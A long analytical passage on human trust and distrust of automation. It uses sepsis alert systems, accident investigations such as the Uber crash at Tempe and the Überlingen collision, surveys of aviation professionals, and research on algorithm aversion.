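### From answered alerts to earlier treatment

In a larger two-year study at five hospitals, Henry and colleagues report that TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and issued 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and did so within three hours for 73%. With most such systems, either users respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts or the hospital needs dedicated staff to handle them. TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

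These figures imply that about 17,000 alerts led a clinician to do an evaluation that did not confirm sepsis. Fighter pilots would not accept such a rate, because an unnecessary recovery takes control of the aircraft away from them, whereas an unnecessary alert takes some of a doctor's time. The old alert is also a relevant comparison, and when other hospitals evaluated similar rules, fewer than 20% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

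The 89% evaluation rate measures adoption, not trust, since a doctor who dismisses an alert has still evaluated it. The 38% confirmation rate is not a pure measure of accuracy, because it also counts any false alerts that doctors accepted because of automation bias.

The evidence of benefit comes from two papers published in 2022. The larger study, *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS*, compared sepsis patients by how clinicians handled the alert. The median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than when they dismissed it, confirmed it later or never answered. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, Adams and colleagues found that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment, when clinicians confirmed the alert promptly.

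Neither paper proves that the alerts caused the improvement. A doctor may confirm an alert quickly because the patient obviously has sepsis, and would have treated that patient quickly without the alert. A quiet shift could speed up both the confirmation and the antibiotics. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but only as far as the records showed it. A trial that introduced TREWS on randomly chosen wards would be more convincing.

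The people who built TREWS also produced most of this evidence. Suchi Saria, who led the work at Johns Hopkins, founded Bayesian Health, a company that sells this kind of technology, and the interview paper lists the company among its authors' affiliations. These ties make the case for an independent evaluation stronger than usual, though they are no reason to dismiss the findings.

### Two other sepsis systems

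Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a major supplier of electronic health records, before an independent evaluation changed its reputation. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

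Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a hospital stay with sepsis than to one without it 63% of the time, when one of each was chosen at random. Guessing would do so 50% of the time, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, flagging only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model to their own patients. That may be fair, but it also means that a hospital can't rely on the supplier's figures.

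In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues, another Michigan group, counted only the scores that Epic's model gave before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a common test when they suspect infection. The model's performance fell to near chance, apparently because it had been picking up signs of the doctors' own suspicion in the records. Such models can therefore look better than they are. Their alerts will often match what the doctor already suspects, which could increase trust while helping few patients. TREWS alerts only once there are signs that a doctor can check, so it might carry a milder form of the same risk, although its researchers did measure whether treatment came sooner.

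The 12% for Epic and the 38% for TREWS are not directly comparable because Wong and colleagues identified sepsis by applying set criteria to the records, while the TREWS figure relies on the judgement of clinicians who had already seen the alert.

Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system, in its emergency department in 2018. Nurses from a rapid response team watch the risk scores and phone the doctor when a patient seems to need attention. *"The Human Body is a Black Box"* (Sendak et al., 2020) describes how the developers built trust by working closely with staff and leaving the diagnosis to doctors, without trying to make the model interpretable. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) report that the nurses had to choose a good moment to call, explain the risk score in terms that a busy doctor would accept, and deal with irritation when the doctor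 disagreed.

Someone who judged Sepsis Watch by the number of alerts answered would credit the software with the nurses' work. If another hospital bought the same model without assigning nurses to it, doctors there might ignore it, even if its predictions were just as good. Both papers explain how staff came to use Sepsis Watch, but neither measures whether patients did better.

### Skill after the AI arrives

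Field studies can also test Bainbridge's claim that skill fades when a machine takes over part of the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Doctors there still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in these colonoscopies and in those from the three months before the AI arrived.

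| Colonoscopies without AI | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After they introduced it | 648 | 22.4% |

Inexperience can't explain the fall of six percentage points, because each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Whether a patient got AI depended on the date of the examination, which makes it less likely that doctors kept the AI for difficult cases. But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, so the patients may have differed, or a heavier workload may have left less time for each examination. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

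Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they have practised for years. It seems at least as likely that their habits changed, and that doctors who are used to seeing growths highlighted search less actively when nothing highlights them. A reminder or an occasional session without AI might restore attention quickly, while lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Researchers could distinguish lost skill from changed habits by withdrawing the AI for several weeks and measuring how soon detection recovers. They would also need data from centres that never introduced AI, to show how much detection rates normally change between seasons.

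## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators work backwards from a single failure, which they can often reconstruct second by second from recordings. Four accidents illustrate the strengths and limits of this evidence. People relied too heavily on a machine in Iraq in 2003 and in Arizona in 2018. An airliner's crew over Germany in 2002 followed a controller's instruction instead of a machine's conflicting one. A helicopter crew off Florida in 2015 engaged an automatic mode too late.

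### Missiles fired at friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British fighter, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* says a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked that aircraft.

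The operators had little information for checking a classification. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and links to other radars were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone". The Army had also trained operators to trust the software, which ran largely automatically. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

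Even very accurate software would have made mistakes in those conditions. If it had misclassified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the missiles it reported would have been friendly aircraft.

The Board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training. This may be difficult because the Board also expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, and a person who must approve every shot may be too slow to stop a missile. It is unclear whether the operators showed automation bias, since they had little evidence against the machine's classification. The full report is classified, and the Board says there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

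### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. This is the only one of the four accidents in which the automated system used machine learning. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before the impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

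| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision but holds back braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
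| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away, at 39 mph |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber intended the one-second delay to prevent violent braking in response to false alarms.

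The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

Lack of training doesn't explain the operator's inattention. Uber's three-week course covered the system's limitations and included practice with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians. But about five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal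 sensors, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of an automated system. This is plausible, but the recordings show that she relied on the car, not that she trusted it, since an operator who was merely bored could look the same on camera.

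### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on board. Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose units coordinate when two aircraft converge, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend.

A controller in Zurich noticed too late that a Tupolev and a Boeing were converging at the same height. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's captain followed the controller. When a copilot with no assigned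 duties on the Tupolev flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, the captain replied, "He is guiding us down."

The controller then repeated his instruction and told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. He did not know what TCAS had advised, and he missed the Boeing crew's radio report that they were descending.

The Tupolev's pilots had taken a TCAS course but had never practised using the system in a simulator. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to TCAS advice, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and TCAS as helpful if the crew had no contact with controllers.

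The BFU gives three possible reasons for the captain's choice, without deciding between them. He may have had high expectations of controllers, doubted that TCAS could override them, or not known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite advice. The last possibility is a good argument for teaching operators how a system works. An operator who ignores good advice usually just loses its benefit, but a pilot who does the opposite of TCAS advice may fly into the path of an aircraft that is following its own.

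The accident is weak evidence that the crew distrusted TCAS in general. The BFU assumes they would have followed it if the controller had not spoken first.

The controller was working alone at two workstations, on two radio frequencies, while his colleague rested. Managers had tolerated this practice for years. The display was not showing its usual conflict alert that night because of work on the radar system. The alert would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He didn't know it was unavailable, so he could have taken the lack of an alert to mean there was no conflict. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach him by phone.

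The BFU identified two immediate causes: the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against TCAS advice. It also blamed Zurich's night staffing and contradictory rules about TCAS. It recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous.

### A hover mode engaged too late

On 10 March 2015, a UH-60M Black Hawk helicopter crashed off Florida during night training, killing four Louisiana National Guardsmen and seven Marines. WUWF's *Black Hawk Crash Caused By "Spatial Disorientation"* (2015) reports that the pilots met fog as they crossed from land to water. A military investigation found that both pilots had lost control because of spatial disorientation, the inability to correctly sense an aircraft's position or motion, according to Good Morning America's *Spatial Disorientation in Fog Cited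 in Black Hawk Crash That Killed 11*. The crew was experienced. One of the guardsmen who died had more than 6,000 flight hours, according to Marine Corps Times' *Black Hawk tragedy* (2015).

In *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, US military researchers Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017) present the crash as a case of fatal distrust of automation. They say the crew set up an automatic hover mode but engaged it far too late. They ask why the crew were reluctant to use automation, but offer no evidence about what the crew thought of the hover mode or how they had learned to use it.

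Disorientation could explain the delay without any distrust. Pilots who don't realise they are disoriented have no reason to ask for help, and those who do may be too busy trying to regain control. The crew had also set up the mode, which suggests that they intended to use it. The stronger lesson is that an aid pilots must switch on may go unused when they are most impaired. Auto-GCAS avoids this problem by acting without pilot input.

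### Causes and hindsight

Investigators can trace how decisions by people in different organisations combined to cause an accident. Before the Überlingen collision, engineers scheduled the radar work, managers allowed one controller to work alone, and a TCAS guide used to train the Tupolev crew described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control. None of these would have caused a collision on its own, so an experiment that varied only one of them could easily have failed to reveal the danger.

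Ranking the causes is harder. Three states commented on the same BFU investigation and disagreed about which failures mattered most. Switzerland wanted the BFU to add a third immediate cause, that the Tupolev had descended below the height the controller had assigned. Russia argued that the Boeing's crew had heard the controller's instructions to the Tupolev and could have avoided the collision. Bahrain wanted more emphasis on organisational failures.

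News coverage can reduce such findings to a question of fault, and the blame tends to fall on the people closest to the accident. Swissinfo headlined its article *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*, although the BFU says its investigations are not meant to assign blame.

Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. After the Tempe crash, a police officer drove the test car towards a colleague standing in for the pedestrian and could see her from 637 feet away. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew someone would be there. The NTSB's more cautious estimate allowed for the bend before the crash site and assumed that an attentive driver might not notice the pedestrian until the car was about 243 feet from the point of impact.

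Reconstructing what each person knew at each moment is one way to limit hindsight bias. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, built a timeline from the perspectives of both crews and the controller. When TCAS told the Tupolev's captain to climb, a controller with radar had just told him to descend quickly, and the aircraft was already descending. The BFU accepts that the captain's decision was understandable from his point of view. A clear rule about which instruction takes priority is therefore a better remedy than telling pilots to use better judgement.

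### The trips that ended safely

Accident reports rarely show how often the same behaviour did no harm. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator of Uber's test car looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. The company's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. In the year before the crash, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, but it checked so rarely that the true number could have been much higher.

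If operators looked away for long periods on half of those 50,000 trips, one death would correspond to a risk of about 1 in 25,000 for each such trip. If they did so on only one trip in a hundred, the risk would be about 1 in 500. The crash report could be the same in both cases. A random sample of the camera recordings would have helped Uber estimate how often operators looked away.

The Defense Science Board's evidence is more balanced because the board reviewed the Patriot's performance throughout the invasion. It judged eight of the nine engagements with ballistic missiles successful and the ninth probably successful. Taken together with the downed fighters, this record suggests that operators needed to trust the Patriot less when friendly aircraft were nearby, but not in general.

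### Finding failures before deployment

Engineers can look for such failures before anyone uses a system. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method based on the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a standard description of decision-making. An air traffic controller observes the traffic, orients by working out what it means, decides on a landing order, and acts by instructing pilots. A landing program has a similar loop but may run through it much faster.

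The method has five steps:

1. Draw the person's and the machine's activities side by side.
2. Mark each point where one passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each exchange.
4. Restate those failures in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace the causes and consequences of each failure through the diagram.

For exchanges in which the machine gives a person information, Larwood and colleagues ask whether the person will use it as the designer intended. They also ask about six properties of the machine's output, which would apply to a landing program as follows.

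| Property | Question about the landing program |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is its sequence acceptable? |
| Bias | Do its bad sequences follow a pattern, such as delaying small aircraft? |
| Variability | Does it give the same sequence if it receives the same data twice? |
| Stability | Does a small change in one aircraft's speed reorder the others? |
| Uncertainty | Does it show how confident it is? |
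| Robustness | Does it get worse gradually near the limits of its operational design domain? |

One worked example is an invented AI that helps an air traffic controller fit an unplanned arrival into the landing sequence. The example was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which a controller with a high workload missed an opportunity to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported on the incident in 2025.

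In the example, the controller and the AI each assess the traffic and choose a place for the extra aircraft. The controller can then use either plan. The critical exchange occurs when the controller observes the AI's decision. The AI's recommended sequence may keep changing, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand.

Tracing these failures forwards reveals two opposite risks. A controller who repeatedly can't understand the recommendations in time may start ignoring them all (disuse) or accepting them without understanding them (misuse). The method does not predict which will happen. The Shannon controllers accepted more advice in heavy traffic, so misuse may be more likely when the controller is busy.

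One possible cause is that the traffic is close to the limits of what the AI can handle. Another is that small changes in the data are reordering the sequence. If two sequences would each cause about 31 minutes of total delay, and the estimates vary by half a minute with every radar update, an AI that always shows the better one may keep switching between them. Engineers could make it keep its current sequence unless another would save at least two minutes. This would make the display steadier but could add up to two minutes of delay, and emergencies would need an exception.

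Larwood and colleagues also suggest warning the controller when conditions approach the AI's limits, though they note that these limits can be hard to detect. Other options are to design for a wider range of conditions than the AI is expected to meet, train controllers to calibrate their trust, and monitor for unusual patterns of acceptance.

The method fits part of the Tempe crash well. Larwood and colleagues warn that one unstable component can make another more unstable. The Uber car's software kept changing its classification of the woman, and each time it did, the path predictor discarded her earlier positions.

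However, the method examines only exchanges that appear in the diagram, and some of the worst failures involved missing exchanges. Uber's system did not alert the operator that it was holding back the brakes, and TCAS did not send its advisories to the Zurich controller. Analysts would have to notice the missing connections themselves. The method also gives no probabilities, so it can't show which of many possible failures deserve attention first.

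Hindsight also makes the method hard to evaluate, because analysts can make almost any accident fit a list of general failures once they know its causes. A fairer test would be to give analysts the original design of a system that later failed, without telling them what happened, and compare the failures they list with the one that occurred.

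## Why operators resist

Accident investigators can often establish that an operator overrode or ignored a machine, but they seldom learn why. Researchers have therefore interviewed and surveyed operators, who cite nuisance alarms, fear of blame and loss of skill, among other reasons. Some psychologists instead think that people give up on an algorithm too quickly after seeing it make a mistake. The remedy depends on the cause, since reducing false alarms requires a better machine and correcting a bias requires training or persuasion.

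### Fighter pilots on planned systems

Interviewers visited eleven US Air Force units and asked 166 F-16 and F-22 pilots about two systems that were not yet in service. One would take control to prevent a mid-air collision, much as Auto-GCAS does to prevent a collision with the ground. The other was an autonomous wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that would fly itself and carry out a pilot's general orders. The pilots read a description of each system and named the biggest barrier to trusting it.

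They worried mainly that the collision system would interfere with normal flying. Fighter pilots fly close together on purpose, to practise combat or inspect each other's aircraft for damage, and a system that misclassified this as danger would keep them from doing their job. They also doubted that the data links between aircraft would be reliable enough.

Pilots had a wider range of worries about the wingman. They were most concerned about the extra work of leading it while flying their own aircraft. They also disliked the lack of a human decision-maker, doubted that the wingman could adapt to new situations, and wondered who would be accountable for it. Some feared that hackers could take it over or that it would fly into them. Pilots may expect more of a machine that makes more decisions, but the wingman was also only a concept, so they had less information to judge it by.

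The interviewers asked pilots to name the biggest barrier, so the answers don't show how many would refuse either system. The pilots also saw advantages, such as sending the wingman against the most dangerous targets.

### What aviation professionals would accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked 231 aviation professionals to rate eight hypothetical uses of AI for comfort, trust and acceptance, in a survey that closed in January 2024. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an average rating of 4.4 out of 7. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, not the 3.5 Berlenga uses, so respondents were closer to neutral than Berlenga's comparison implies.

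Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74%) rejected at least one use. This is weak evidence of general hostility, because even if only 30% of people had rejected each use, independently of the others, 94% would have rejected at least one.

The total also includes people who doubted themselves rather than the AI. In one case, respondents imagined being air traffic controllers in 2035 who must suddenly take over from an AI after a cyberattack. Asked how ready they were to work without it, 49% answered negatively. Berlenga counts these answers as non-acceptance, although they suggest that respondents feared losing an AI they had come to depend on.

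Another case concerned a go-around, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away to try again. Respondents imagined flying with an AI assistant that automatically starts a go-around if the landing looks unsafe but lets the pilot override it.

| Rating of the go-around assistant | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 60% | 16% | 24% |
| Trust that it is at least as safe as a pilot | 59% | 15% | 26% |
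| Acceptance | 50% | 16% | 34% |

More people trusted the assistant than would accept it. EASA asked the 64 people who rejected it what would change their minds and what other concerns they had, and sorted their answers into 330 points, about five per person. The respondents raised human oversight 49 times, accountability 35 times and mistrust of the technology 15 times. These are counts of comments rather than people, but they suggest that a more reliable assistant would not have satisfied everyone.

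The sample may not represent the people who would use such systems. EASA circulated the survey online and among its AI community. Of the respondents, 76% worked directly with AI and 17% worked for national aviation authorities. Berlenga's profile of the respondents doesn't separate pilots and controllers from other technical staff.

### Control rooms

Control-room operators in power grids, emergency services and shipping tend to accept automation for routine work but want to make the most consequential decisions themselves. Emergency dispatchers are relatively open to software that filters information and ranks alerts, because they work under time pressure. Grid operators accept automated monitoring but not large unsupervised changes, which could affect a whole region. Maritime operators use automation less because they doubt it can handle the variable conditions they face. These differences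 between industries are tentative because they come from a literature review, not a survey that asked each group the same questions.

### Opinions about systems nobody has used

Most of these respondents judged a system from a few paragraphs. EASA described the go-around assistant without stating how often it would be wrong. One respondent might have imagined an unnecessary go-around every ten years while another imagined one every week, and both could sensibly have given opposite answers.

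Operators' opinions of a system can change quickly. After their interviews, most of the fighter pilots talked to an expert on the collision-avoidance system, who showed them a video of a successful test at close range. The interviewers noticed that the pilots' trust rose almost immediately, though they did not measure it. The pilots' objections may therefore have been weaker than they sounded. But one successful test is weak evidence of reliability, so the video could also have produced too much trust.

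People may also act differently from what they say. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment rated advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from AI, but it still misled them when it was wrong. Operators may also give the most respectable of several reasons, since telling a regulator that a system is unsafe is easier than saying that it threatens their pay. Researchers could test stated reasons by changing one thing at a time, for example offering the same go-around assistant under two different rules about who is liable for its mistakes.

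### False alarms, checking and fit

The evidence is strongest for nuisance activations, because what operators say matches what they do. Pilots switched off the early ground-collision warnings that came too soon, and the interviewed fighter pilots feared the same problem in a system they had never flown. Designers can also test this explanation by reducing the false alarms and seeing whether operators use the system more.

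Some operators object that they cannot check a machine's decision in time. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the US Air Force's programme for command and communications networks, argued for starting with narrow uses of AI because people still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like, as he says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. His argument is close to the verification theory of explanations, but it is a manager's opinion, not a finding about what operators accept.

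Pilots' associations object to AI systems whose workings people can't inspect. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a December 2025 position paper from the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), calls "black box" systems unsuitable for use on board aircraft, in air traffic control or in maintenance. The associations want people to be able to trace a system's inputs, processing and decisions.

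That demand makes sense for investigators, who need to find out why a system failed. Operators may not need the same information while they work. Clinicians used the sepsis alert TREWS without it, because they could examine the patient. A pilot with ten seconds to act can't study a neural network, however well documented, but may be able to check whether the runway is clear.

Operators also complain that systems fit poorly with their work, which can happen even when a system is accurate. The fighter pilots' worry about workload is one example. Another is a comment about the go-around assistant, which EASA recorded ten times, that landing involves more than the criteria for a go-around. For instance, a pilot who is short of fuel may have good reason to accept a landing slightly outside the usual limits. Shannon controllers rejected safe solutions, including their own, which suggests that fit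 also varies from moment to moment and is hard to design for.

Operators might find fewer such problems if they helped design the system, because designers tend to oversimplify how people will use it. The developers of the TREWS alert consulted staff, and clinicians came to use it widely, but no hospital introduced it without consultation for comparison, so the effect of consulting staff is unknown. Exclusion from the design is a plausible reason for refusal, but it has less evidence than the other reasons.

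### Blame without control

Operators may also refuse a system because they expect to be blamed for its mistakes. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an operator with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

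One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the wings stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. American news outlets focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft.

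Certification can reinforce this pattern. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. If the software met its standard and the aircraft still crashed, only the pilot is left to blame. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the software controls.

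Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because investigators had spent months on the problem before the public heard of it, and the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often operators take undeserved blame. She writes about public perceptions in America, not legal liability, and doesn't claim that fear of blame makes operators refuse automation. The EASA survey comes closer to supporting that claim, because objectors to the go-around assistant mentioned accountability more than twice as often as mistrust of the technology. When EASA asked who should be accountable when a person works with an AI, the most common answer was the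 organisation deploying it (39%) and the least common was the human user (6%).

Fear of blame can also make operators accept advice they doubt. A doctor who overrules a correct alert may have more to explain than a doctor who follows a wrong one, because the record will show the alert. ECA and IFALPA warn that if responsibility is unclear, pilots may act to shift liability rather than to get the best outcome. They want AI to have no more authority or liability than any other aircraft system, and pilots' control to match their responsibility.

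### Skill, jobs and authority

Respondents who said they weren't ready to take over after the cyberattack mostly asked for practice. They made 30 comments calling for regular manual work and 20 for recurrent training, although the imagined controllers already trained in a simulator every three months. Their concern is reasonable, given that detection fell among Polish endoscopists after AI arrived. That supports protecting time for manual work, but it supports refusing the system only if an employer won't provide that time.

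Threats to jobs and status produced angrier answers. Of the EASA cases, an AI that monitors a pilot's body for signs of workload drew the most comments (580 of 2,395). Of those who answered, 35% rejected it, often because they considered it an invasion of privacy or a danger to their careers. Asked what would make it acceptable, one person replied, "Nothing. Would quit job." Another had "absolutely zero trust" that management wouldn't use it as an excuse to cut costs.

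These operators distrust their employer more than the machine. A more accurate sensor would not reassure them and might alarm them further, but a binding limit on who can see the data might help.

### Algorithm aversion

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the psychological explanation "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In five experiments, participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would perform or how US states would rank by number of airline passengers. Some first saw an algorithm make similar forecasts and learned how far off they were. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the algorithm's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

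In forecasting experiments, people who had seen an algorithm perform were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it do better. They seemed to lose confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. The aversion was an error in their experiments, because participants earned less by refusing the better forecaster.

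Their 2018 follow-up found a simple way to reduce the effect. Participants forecast students' test scores and could use an algorithm that made imperfect predictions. About a third chose it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust them slightly. Allowing changes of up to two points worked about as well as allowing up to ten. Participants who could make changes also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the algorithm.

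This supports the pilots' associations when they ask for systems that pilots can override. It also resembles Westin and colleagues' suggestion that controllers be able to set the gap between aircraft. However, if even trivial control makes people accept an algorithm, a supplier could win acceptance by adding an adjustment that does nothing useful. Operators need enough control to correct a dangerous error, and a two-point adjustment might not provide it.

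### Algorithm appreciation

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite pattern in 2019. Their participants estimated things such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. Everyone received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. In one experiment, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from people.

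The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and participants in Dietvorst's experiments who had not seen the algorithm perform were also fairly willing to use it. The studies also compared the algorithm with different alternatives. Logg and colleagues compared it with other people's judgement, and found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between it and their own judgement.

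Resistance to AI also depends on the task. Qin and colleagues pooled 163 studies in 2025 and concluded that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than a person and think the decision need not account for individual circumstances. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a person. This would help explain why people may welcome an AI that forecasts traffic but resist one that decides on a patient's treatment.

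Experienced operators see the machine's errors, have their own judgement as the alternative, and are experts, all of which are associated with algorithm aversion. In one of Logg's experiments, national security professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than members of the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Yet radiologists and other doctors have followed wrong advice in many experiments. Expertise therefore doesn't always lead people to reject advice, and a general dislike of algorithms can't explain both results.

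### When refusal is reasonable

The forecasting experiments make refusal look irrational partly because they measure all errors on the same scale. In safety-critical work, a machine that makes fewer errors can still do more harm. Suppose 10% of a controller's landing sequences are poor, and each poor one causes a 3-minute delay. Only 5% of a program's sequences are poor, but each causes a 20-minute delay because the program's mistakes are strange and slow to untangle. The average delay per sequence is 0.3 minutes for the controller and 1 minute for the program, so the controller is right to prefer working by hand even though the program is more accurate.

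Refusal was clearly justified on a Lion Air flight in October 2018. A faulty sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX down repeatedly. The crew cut power to the motor MCAS was using and flew safely to Jakarta. The next day, MCAS did the same thing in the same aircraft with a different crew. They fought it but did not disable it in time, and all 189 people on board died.

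At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators caused great damage by overriding the machine. Emergency pumps had started automatically to cool the reactor, but the operators believed there was too much water and shut the pumps off. More than a third of the uranium core melted, though nobody has directly attributed any deaths to the accident. As Elish describes, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Their conclusion was wrong but reasonable given the misleading instruments.

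The operator's reason for a refusal is therefore a better test of whether it is rational than how the refusal turns out. The reason should be true and should still apply if the machine improved. False alarms are a good reason to ignore a system, but only until engineers fix them. Algorithm aversion probably does its damage after the fix, by making people slow to return to a system that now works. Another explanation for the delay, from Gao and Lee's model, is that operators may not see a system improve while it is switched off.

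### When someone else refuses

Unions can also keep a system out of use, and they don't always share the views of the operators they negotiate for. The European Cockpit Association opposes plans to let one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies with the help of automation. It called the plans a "dangerous gamble" in The Next Web's *Automation plans for planes are ‘dangerous gamble,’ EU pilots warn* (2024). In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it also warns against rules that could give AI even limited authority to act in safety-critical situations.

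ECA and IFALPA say AI should only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome. That would rule out the go-around assistant, which half of those who rated it in EASA's survey would accept. It would also seem to rule out an AI version of Auto-GCAS for airliners, which would have to act without waiting for the pilot. The survey's respondents weren't all pilots, so its results don't prove that the associations disagree with their members.

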